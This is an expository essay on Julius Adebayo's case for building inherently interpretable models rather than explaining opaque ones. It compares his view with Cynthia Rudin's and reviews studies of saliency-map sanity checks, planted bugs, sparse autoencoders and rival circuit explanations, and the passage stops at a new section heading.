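# Julius Adebayo's case for building interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones

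## What Adebayo argues, and where he differs from Cynthia Rudin

Interpretability research studies why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. This is hard with modern neural networks because they compute their answers with millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. Researchers can apply a method to a finished model that its training made no provision for, which produces a post hoc explanation. Or they can build an inherently interpretable model by training it so that specified explanations of its output are part of its own computation. Most interpretability work on large language models starts with a finished model, but Julius Adebayo, a machine-learning researcher, thinks researchers should build interpretable models instead.

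Adebayo grew up in Nigeria and studied mechanical engineering in the United States before he moved into machine learning. MIT News lists three MIT degrees, two master's (2015 and 2016) and a doctorate (2022). In between, he was a resident with the Google Brain team, where he assessed explanation methods for neural networks; he told Google (2017) that he had come to deep learning "as a skeptic". He is now chief executive of Guide Labs, which he co-founded. The company raised $9.3 million in seed funding, led by Initialized Capital, to market the kind of interpretable model he recommends, and Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, announced a platform that runs on its language model, Steerling-8B. This commercial interest is a reason to treat the company's accounts of its own product with care, but it is less of a reason to doubt his criticism of other methods, which he was working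 on years before he had a product to sell.

### One example of each approach

COMPAS is a proprietary risk score that American judges use in parole and bail decisions, and its maker keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race carried weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, treats this post hoc explanation as a cautionary tale in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She points out that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Such an explanation would fit the outputs but lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does when one intervenes on it. Changing a defendant's race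 would change ProPublica's prediction but might not change the COMPAS score.

Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on the Broward County data are similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors, and people can understand the three rules without a second model to explain them.

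### The argument in *Interpretable Intelligence*

Adebayo set out his own case in an essay that he published in December 2024 and revised in March 2026. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, argues in effect as follows:

1. Ordinary training rewards a model for good predictions and for nothing else.
2. It therefore leaves the model's internal organisation unconstrained. The model may, for instance, represent one idea in several different ways.
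3. Post hoc tools assume that the internals have some particular organisation, which nobody created.
4. Their output may therefore look right and be wrong, and the user cannot tell which.
5. So the constraint belongs in training, where developers can give the model the structure that the explanation relies on.

Adebayo cites an experiment by Vafa and colleagues to show that good predictions do not require orderly internals. Their language model, trained on Manhattan taxi rides, gave turn-by-turn directions with near-perfect accuracy. But the street map implicit in the model had roads at impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

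The company's technical paper of August 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), explains the claim about hidden assumptions tool by tool, starting from what a user wants to know. Adebayo supervised the work. Feature attribution, for example, gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to the output. Many such methods compute a gradient, the rate at which the output changes under a vanishingly small change to the input. But the user usually wants to know what would have happened if a word had been absent. The gradient answers that only if the model behaves almost linearly over the whole distance between the word's presence and its absence, and ordinary training does not encourage this.

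One could instead delete the word and measure how the model's response changes. But the word has to be replaced with something, typically a zero vector or a random token, and if the model wasn't trained on such inputs, its response may reflect how it extrapolates rather than the word's role. A probe is a small classifier that detects a topic from the model's internal activity. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Madsen and colleagues make similar criticisms of written chains of reasoning and of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

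Even if nobody designed a network's internal organisation, the network might settle into regular structure because that helps it predict, and a tool that happened to match the structure would then work. In the essay, Adebayo flatly calls the belief in such tidy representations false. Madsen and colleagues are more guarded in the technical paper, where they allow that each post hoc method can succeed in principle but object that standard training does not guarantee it. Guide Labs makes a stronger claim than either on its team page, describing the explanations of models trained only for performance as "mostly unrelated" to how those models decide. The point about guarantees seems hard to dispute, and it matters to anyone who has to vouch for a model before deploying it. Whether post hoc explanations usually fail is an empirical question that arguments about training objectives cannot settle.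 Adebayo does offer evidence, including a test in which attributions still looked plausible after he had randomised a model's last layer.

A sceptic could also object that the conclusion doesn't follow, because researchers could leave training alone and check each explanation by intervening on the finished model. Guide Labs partly answers this by arguing that the check is itself unreliable when the intervention puts the model into a state that never occurred in training. That argument is most convincing for crude deletions and less so for changes that keep the input natural, such as swapping one ordinary word for another.

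Adebayo also concedes that feature attributions can give genuine insight if people use them carefully and know how the model was trained. So although he calls post hoc methods "reading tea leaves", he objects more narrowly to applying a tool to a model whose training gives no reason to expect the tool to work. His research fits this reading. ML Anthology lists a 2023 paper he wrote with Samuel Don Stanton and others on regularisation schemes (adjustments to training) that make feature attributions faithful.

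Adebayo's teaching also covers both approaches. At NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, *Explain AI Models* (Zhang, Lakkaraju and Adebayo, 2025) was a tutorial on post hoc methods and their alternatives. Another session, *Technical Deep Dive 2* (Adebayo, 2025), dealt with inherently interpretable language models. One set of notes on that session, *Explainable AI (xAI) Tutorials*, records much practical advice on making familiar tools trustworthy. For example, hiding random parts of the input during training makes gradients agree with the effect of removing a word. The essay contains much less about repairing such tools and more about replacing the old approach. The context for his argument has changed too. Guide Labs' launch pitch, Y Combinator's *Guide Labs interpretable foundation models*, focused on medicine, lending and drug discovery, whereas the revised essay opens with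 superintelligence.

### Guide Labs' five conditions

Madsen and colleagues turn the recommendation into a definition. A central term in it is the concept, a topic or idea that a person can recognise, paired with a variable inside the model. A model counts as inherently interpretable only with respect to a stated kind of explanation and a stated set of interventions, and its training must secure five conditions:

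- Nativeness: the variables that the explanation refers to are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a set tolerance, how much an intervention will change the output.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the interventions in question.
- Interpretation: the description that people read for each variable is true of what the variable encodes.
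- Coverage: the variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder openly.

A language model gives every candidate token, roughly a word or piece of a word, a score called a logit before it turns the scores into probabilities. An explanation agrees with the model if $|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$, where $\Delta\ell_y$ is the change in the logit of token $y$ that an intervention actually causes, $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change the explanation predicts without running the experiment, and $\xi$ is the tolerance. If the architecture computes the logit by adding up the contributions of its concepts, $\xi$ can be zero, because removing a concept that contributes 2 lowers the logit by 2.

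An explanation can pass this test and still mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Removing the variable changes the output by the predicted amount, so the arithmetic is correct, but someone who reads the label will misunderstand what the model relied on. Nativeness and agreement can follow from the network's design, but someone has to check whether the labels are true and measure how much of the prediction the concepts carry. Whoever applies the definition also chooses the tolerance and the required share, so a customer learns little from the phrase "inherently interpretable" without those figures.

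The definition also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the model as a whole. Madsen and colleagues call it "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say it makes no global claim about every neuron. A network could compute its concepts in a way no human can follow and still meet all five conditions.

### Rudin's route to a similar conclusion

Rudin also tells developers to stop explaining opaque models and build interpretable ones, but her central argument does not depend on how models are trained. She treats an explanation as a separate model that imitates most of a black box's behaviour. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary, so any explanation that doesn't must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user who does not know which tenth cannot rely on it for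 any particular case.

This argument applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. It does not apply to partial statements, such as "deleting this word lowers the score by 2", which can be exactly true without replacing the model. Rudin's separate complaint about these is that they leave out too much. Her example is the saliency map, a feature attribution drawn over an image. The map for why a photograph shows a Siberian husky can look essentially the same as the map for why the same photograph shows a transverse flute, because it marks where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. So Rudin objects to explaining a black box at all, while Adebayo blames the training and thinks better training can remove the problem.

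Rudin's other main claim is that interpretable models are not, in general, less accurate on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or number of arrests. Many developers assume they must be. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came after engineers could read the simple models and correct errors in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and one of them won a prize. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports a keynote in which she called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability unnecessary and often simply wrong.

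Rudin acknowledges that building interpretable models can be difficult. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every rule. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, although CORELS solved the Florida case in under a minute.

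### Two uses of the Rashomon set

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the many different models that fit the same data about equally well, to explain why an accurate simple model should exist. Data are finite and often noisy, so they don't determine a single best model. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models, and a developer can pick one. She offered this as a conjecture in 2018. By the time of a 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she and her collaborators had proved several results showing that noise lets simple models match complex ones under very general conditions.

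Madsen and colleagues draw a warning from the same set of models. If many models predict equally well but work differently internally, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one arbitrary member of the set, and another training run might have produced a model with a different explanation. They cite work in which models of nearly equal accuracy gave the same feature opposite signs. They propose fixing the terms of the explanation in advance, so that every run uses the same list of concepts, stand-in for a missing word and way of splitting up the logit.

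A shared list of concepts makes explanations from different runs comparable, but two models could still attribute the same sentence to different concepts on the list. Rudin's simple models are arbitrary in this sense too. In the AIhub interview, she warns that a variable that matters in one good model may be unimportant in another. This arbitrariness matters less to someone debugging the model a hospital has installed, who needs the truth about that particular model. It becomes a problem when people treat an explanation as a finding about the world, or expect it to hold after the model is retrained.

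### Would a concept layer satisfy Rudin?

Guide Labs cites Rudin as a forerunner, but a language model with billions of parameters is far more complex than three rules about age and arrests. Her 2018 paper nonetheless does not rule out calling such a model interpretable. She holds that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and comes in degrees, from models in which people can see how all the variables work together to models with only light constraints on their form. She also accepts some deep networks as interpretable. Her group built an image classifier whose last stage compares parts of a photograph with learned examples, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. She counts those comparisons as real explanations because the network uses them to decide, even though ordinary neural-network layers produce the features it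 compares. In a 2021 talk, *Can we design deep learning models that are inherently interpretable?*, she presented another method, "concept whitening", which disentangles a network's internal space.

By that precedent, a layer of named concepts just before the output should count as the right kind of constraint, though it would be towards the weaker end of Rudin's scale. Her yardstick for structured data is the number of things people can keep in mind at once, about five to nine, but Steerling-8B may divide a single logit among as many as 160 concepts.

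Rudin's recent remarks suggest a more basic obstacle. For bird photographs, she could base her standard on how experts explain a classification to each other, by pointing at parts of the picture, but she sees no equivalent for text. In an undated interview, Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, she said that the field lacks even a definition of interpretability for systems like ChatGPT, and she compared their handling of information to a smoothie. In August 2026 she told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what the word means for them. Neither interview mentions Guide Labs, whose paper that month offered its own definition. Madsen and colleagues base it on three questions a user might ask: what in the input mattered, which ideas were responsible, and which training data the output resembles. Even with answers to all three,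 a judge or a doctor could still be unable to follow how the ideas led to the output, a step that Rudin's three rules make clear.

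## Experiments on explanations of image classifiers

Adebayo's distrust of post hoc explanations goes back to three studies he led between 2018 and 2022. All three tested explanations of image classifiers, and most of the methods were feature attributions drawn as saliency maps. The classifiers are small and old by present standards, so the results can't settle how well anyone can explain a current language model.

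### Randomising the network

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Even a map that highlights the bird in a photograph may not explain the network, because an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model, also outlines the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed a weaker test than correctness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains a network, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned.

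They did this in two ways. In the parameter test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a map that stays the same after the shuffling cannot be explaining a real relationship between images and labels. They used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

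The methods fared very differently:

- The plain gradient passed. So did GradCAM, which computes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer.
- Guided backpropagation failed. It alters the gradient calculation by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps hardly changed in the parameter test however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies these maps by GradCAM's, failed too.
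- Input times gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, gave a mixed result. So did integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. A viewer could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But many scores had changed sign, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

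*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a similar division on images, where all the methods that do not modify the gradient calculation produced different saliency maps when the model's weights were randomized.

A four-pixel example shows how a map can look unchanged when the model is completely different. Suppose a linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The gradient for each pixel is then its weight. The input is (0, 0, 9, 0).

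| | Original model | After replacing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, which are also the gradient map | (1, 2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, −1, 1) |
| Score | 9 | −9 |
| Input times gradient | (0, 0, 9, 0) | (0, 0, −9, 0) |
| The same map in absolute value | (0, 0, 9, 0) | (0, 0, 9, 0) |

The score has flipped, but the two maps look identical if you compare only their brightness, because a map can be bright only at the one non-zero pixel. Much the same happens with a handwritten digit on a black background.

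One can also use the example to object to the test. Three of the pixels are zero and contribute nothing to either score, so a faithful explanation of either model would highlight only the third pixel. The viewer is misled only because the absolute value hides the sign. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who found that their method passes the test if the signs are kept.

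Two well-known attribution methods passed the 2018 tests, although the last-layer test in Adebayo's revised essay, which covers fifteen methods, gives the impression that all of them fail. Adebayo and colleagues offered the 2018 work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Guided backpropagation failed, which is a good reason not to use it for debugging but isn't evidence against the gradient.

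### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images had confounded the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. An untrained network will respond to it, and a trained network should too, so their saliency maps may agree even if the saliency method is good. Many ImageNet photographs also contain one centred object.

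Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to use something that a random one would not single out. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the pair determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test on this task. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a map is useless for debugging if it does not depend on the model, but they argue that once the tasks are better chosen, the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. Their result shows that guided backpropagation does depend on the model in some cases, though someone with an ordinary ImageNet classifier would still get much the same map from a network with random weights.

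Binder and colleagues began from a conflict between two kinds of test. In one, they replaced the regions that each map ranked highest with blurred patches and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules, clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on this test. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below both the gradient and integrated gradients.

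They gave two reasons for the conflict. One is that the test favours noisy maps. It scores a method by how little its maps before and after randomisation resemble each other, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

The other is that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no random layer on top can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose a randomised unit receives signals from two equally large groups of units, and every signal from one group is at least ten times as strong as any from the other. If the strong group pushes the unit up,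 Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weak group at most about a 3% chance of pushing it up further. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, they found that the outputs before and after randomising a single layer were still clearly correlated. Only the last layer is random in the picture in Adebayo's essay, so a faithful method should produce maps with some resemblance to each other.

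Several of these researchers had a stake in the matter because they had helped to develop LRP, some versions of which do badly in the randomisation test. They admit that their blurring test has problems too. It creates partly implausible images, and its results depend on the choice of replacement, which is also Guide Labs' objection to deleting words. But the argument about noise doesn't depend on the blurring test, and it seems decisive against using randomisation scores to rank methods. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation affects the explanation.

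Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. Another drops the similarity score and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes once the weights are random. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes a small change to the explanations instead. It compares the gradients for all the labels rather than using only the gradient for the chosen one, which lets input times gradient and LRP pass. The paper says only that this "possibly" improves the maps, and a better score alone could not show that it does.

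People still conclude too much when an explanation method passes the 2018 randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a newer kind of image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after the weights are randomised, and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Showing that they are faithful would require changing the highlighted regions and checking whether the output responds as the maps imply.

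### Planted bugs

A network with random weights makes useless predictions, so few developers need a saliency map to detect the problem. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) turned to more realistic faults. They planted bugs in the training data, in the model and in the images it received after training, then tested which bugs the attributions revealed.

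To create a spurious correlation, the researchers pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy. The saliency maps did reveal this reliance on the background. The researchers compared each map with the one they would expect from a network that used only the background, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. All fifteen methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. With a stricter expected map, which spread importance evenly over the background, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.1.

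The maps were less useful for other bugs. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the one from a network that had learned the correct label (similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99). Randomizing the weights in the upper layers again barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation and related methods. When the team gave a picture of clothing to a network trained on other kinds of images, the map could look like one from a network trained on clothing, although for most methods the order in which the pixels ranked was almost unrelated between the two maps.

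They then asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They firmly rejected a model trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. A model that relied on backgrounds got a median rating of 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) and 3 with integrated gradients. The sound model's medians for the same three methods were 4, 4 and 3.

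Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people fail to identify defective models using attributions and rely on predictions instead. This seems too harsh for the background bug. With two of the three methods, ratings dropped from 4 to 2, and most participants said that the maps had not highlighted what they expected. The test photographs had the same artificial backgrounds as the training set, so the predictions were probably mostly right and would have given few signs of the bug. But participants might have become suspicious without any map if they noticed that beagles always stood in a canyon. Every participant saw maps, so the study can't show whether the maps or the backgrounds lowered the ratings. The researchers also point out that wrong breeds are easy to spot, and that people may rely more on explanations in a task they know less about.

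### Signals the user does not know about

The researchers knew where to look in the 2020 experiments. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

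To study her position, they trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal in one class of each: a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test each network, they added the signal to images without it that the network had placed in another class. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the signal. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every signal.

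The experiments covered three families of explanation. The first consisted of four attribution methods. The second was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. The third ranks training images by how much each one influences the network's error on a given test image.

The figures below are the attribution results for hand X-rays, from which the network estimated the maturity of a child's bones. Each is a similarity on the same scale as before.

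| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag, image has it: map against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network relies on the blur, image has it: map against the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Normal network, image has the tag: map against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
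| Image has no tag: map from the tag-reliant network against map from a normal one | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A user who suspects the tag and looks at tagged images will see the tag highlighted. But the methods also highlight it, only somewhat less strongly, when the network ignores it. They miss the blur, though this result is less certain because an appendix lists much higher blur scores (0.49 to 0.92) for what appears to be the same comparison.

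The other families also depended on the user's suspicions. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them, but it missed the blur even when the user tested for it. Scores for the anatomical concepts a radiologist would check, such as the wrist, did not reveal any problem. The ranking of training images exposed the tag only if the user chose a tagged test image and noticed that the top-ranked images had tags too. A method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only a quarter of cases.

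The unknown case matters most for oversight because someone who already suspects the tag hardly needs an explanation. They can paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how many predictions change, which is how the researchers confirmed that their networks relied on spurious signals. An explanation would be most useful if it revealed a fault that nobody had thought to test for, and an auditor of someone else's model will rarely have a complete list of possible faults.

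But the study tests a severe version of the unknown case, because the last row of the table assumes that the user sees only images without the signal. In a hospital whose X-rays carry tags, an engineer browsing saliency maps would come across highlighted tags even if she hadn't thought of them, and she could then run the pasting test to rule out a false alarm. The figures in the last row are also hard to interpret. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so for three of the four methods the spurious network's maps did differ from the normal network's. However, the engineer has no normal network to compare with, and two normal networks might differ by as much.

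A study with 200 participants came closer to practice, and this time a control group saw predictions without explanations. The participants rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. Some had heard about possible spurious signals beforehand, and others had not. These are the median ratings for the spurious model:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
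| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that only the warned TCAV group rejected the bad model. But even among people who weren't warned, every kind of explanation lowered that model's rating by a point. The unwarned SmoothGrad and TCAV groups gave the normal model a 4, so their lower rating of the bad model did not come from general distrust. The training-image ranking lowered the normal model's rating to 3 as well, so it did not help people tell the models apart. Explanations therefore made some users more doubtful about a bad model, but a median rating of 3 would not reliably stop anyone from deploying it.

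*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, and its subtitle says that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a single score for all types of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had used a different statistical comparison for each type. A better score could show that an explanation contains evidence of the fault, but only user studies can test whether a person looking at the explanation would notice that evidence.

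None of the three studies compared ordinary networks with networks trained to support their explanations, so they are evidence for Adebayo's criticism but not yet for his remedy. The 2022 paper cites one result that points towards the remedy. Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of conventionally trained networks do not indicate which features the networks rely on, but that this problem disappears in networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their input. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of their findings, since they tested only conventionally trained networks.

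## Does the criticism hold for mechanistic interpretability?

A saliency map shows at most which parts of an input a network is sensitive to. Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious. Its researchers try to work out a trained network's internal computation from its neurons, directions and circuits (groups of connected neurons that together carry out a task), and they can intervene on those parts to see what changes. Adebayo still argues that the problem with feature attributions "returns in a new form" here.

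### Four tools and two conditions

Madsen and colleagues classify interpretability tools for language models by which requirement they fail. A tool fails agreement if it doesn't predict what an intervention will do, and it fails validity if it uses interventions that training hasn't prepared the model for.

| Tool | What it measures | What users often take it to show | Condition it breaks, according to Guide Labs |
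|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether a small classifier can detect a topic from the model's internal activity | The model uses the topic | Agreement |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which few entries of a learned dictionary add up to the internal activity | The model computes with those entries | Agreement |
| Perturbation method | How the output changes when something else replaces part of the input | How much that part mattered | Validity |
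| Written chain of thought | Nothing directly: it is text that the model produces along with its answer | How the model reached the answer | Agreement |

A problem with probes is that they can detect information a model does not use. While a model adds two numbers, its internal activity may also encode the language of the question. A probe will detect the language, although changing the language would not change the sum. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes recovered information accurately even from randomised representations, so a probe's accuracy may be weak evidence of what the model has learned.

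But "breaks agreement" is too strong. A probe's accuracy doesn't predict what an intervention will do, so an intervention can't contradict it, and a researcher can test whether the model uses the information by erasing it and seeing whether the output changes. Madsen and colleagues accept that such tests rule out some false discoveries, but they say a gap remains between what a model contains and what it uses. The criticism of perturbation also has an exception in models trained to fill in masked words, which have already seen inputs with words missing. The table is best read as a list of what each tool leaves unproven without further work.

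### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Sparse autoencoders rest on the idea that a model represents more topics than it has neurons, by giving each topic its own direction in a space where directions can overlap. If $x$ is the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction for dictionary entry $j$ and $z_j$ is how active the entry is. Training rewards a close approximation with few active entries. People then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. In this way researchers have found entries for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states, but the training objective does not ask whether the model uses an entry to produce its output.

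Guide Labs leans most heavily on a test of whether training the dictionary matters. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 entries on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They compared these with three handicapped versions:

- Random decoder: the directions $d_j$ are random and never change.
- Near-random decoder: each direction starts out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated).
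- Random encoder: the weights that decide which texts activate an entry are random, and only the thresholds and the directions $d_j$ learn.

The near-random version did almost as well as the ordinary one. In one test, a language model described each entry, and a second copy used the description to guess which of 100 passages activated that entry. The guesses were right 90% of the time for ordinary autoencoders and 88% for near-random ones. The versions differ more clearly in how much of the variation in the model's activity the autoencoder reproduces, and in a score for causal editing, such as altering entries so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French.

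| Measure | Ordinary | Near-random decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Adebayo's essay and the Guide Labs paper both report that random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. In causal editing, only the near-random version does, and it learns more than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is large in a space with over 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The versions with fully random parts did clearly worse at editing, so that score reflects some of what training adds. Trained and random versions were harder to tell apart when the task was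 to detect a topic, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single best entry. At one setting of that task, the random decoder equalled the ordinary autoencoder (both 0.70), perhaps because almost any topic will line up with some of the 73,728 random directions.

If a baseline scores as well as a tool, the score can't be used to show that the tool works. The tool's findings may still be meaningful, because the tool and the baseline both read the activity of the same trained model and may both pick up real structure in it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

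*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) comes closer to Adebayo's 2018 test, since it randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. The scores for reconstruction and for readable descriptions are similar for trained and random models. A random model has learned nothing, so the readable entries in its dictionary presumably reflect regularities in the input text. An auditor therefore cannot infer from sensible labels alone that a model uses those concepts.

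Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and checked whether autoencoders could find them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them and the others recovered almost none.

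This result counts against sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't support Adebayo's claim that post hoc tools fail because training never created the structure they are meant to find. The researchers had put that structure in, and most of the autoencoders still missed it. A bad dictionary could therefore result from a disorganised network or a poor tool, and the test on Gemma cannot show which.

Adebayo also objects that autoencoders trained from different random seeds produce different sets of features. Both sets could still be accurate, since one run might produce a single feature for dogs and another run separate features for terriers and hounds. But an auditor can't assume that either set matches the concepts the model itself uses.

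### When many explanations fit

Researchers can face the same difficulty when they look for an algorithm inside a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had learned "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program can compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

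The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within it that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that might carry out their steps. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to neurons so that swapping the neurons' values had exactly the predicted effect, and each algorithm had at least one such match. So an explanation can agree perfectly with the interventions even when another explanation, describing a different mechanism, agrees perfectly too.

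The problem grew with network size, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the layers widened from two neurons to five. The problem shrank when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger and learn many more tasks, so these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks are far simpler than language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why.

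Madsen and colleagues rely on *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper led by Méloux. It generalises the point and recommends treating explanations as statistical claims about causes. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a statistical error made a dead salmon appear to have brain activity.

Whether rival explanations matter depends on what people want from them. Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist can accept several, provided each one predicts or controls the model's behaviour. But explanations that agree on every tested input may differ on an untested one. Guide Labs avoids the problem by asking only how much each concept contributed to a logit. If a model's design makes each logit a sum of contributions from a fixed list of concepts, that question has one correct answer. There could still be as many rival explanations as before for how the network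 arrived at those concepts.

### Reading activations as text

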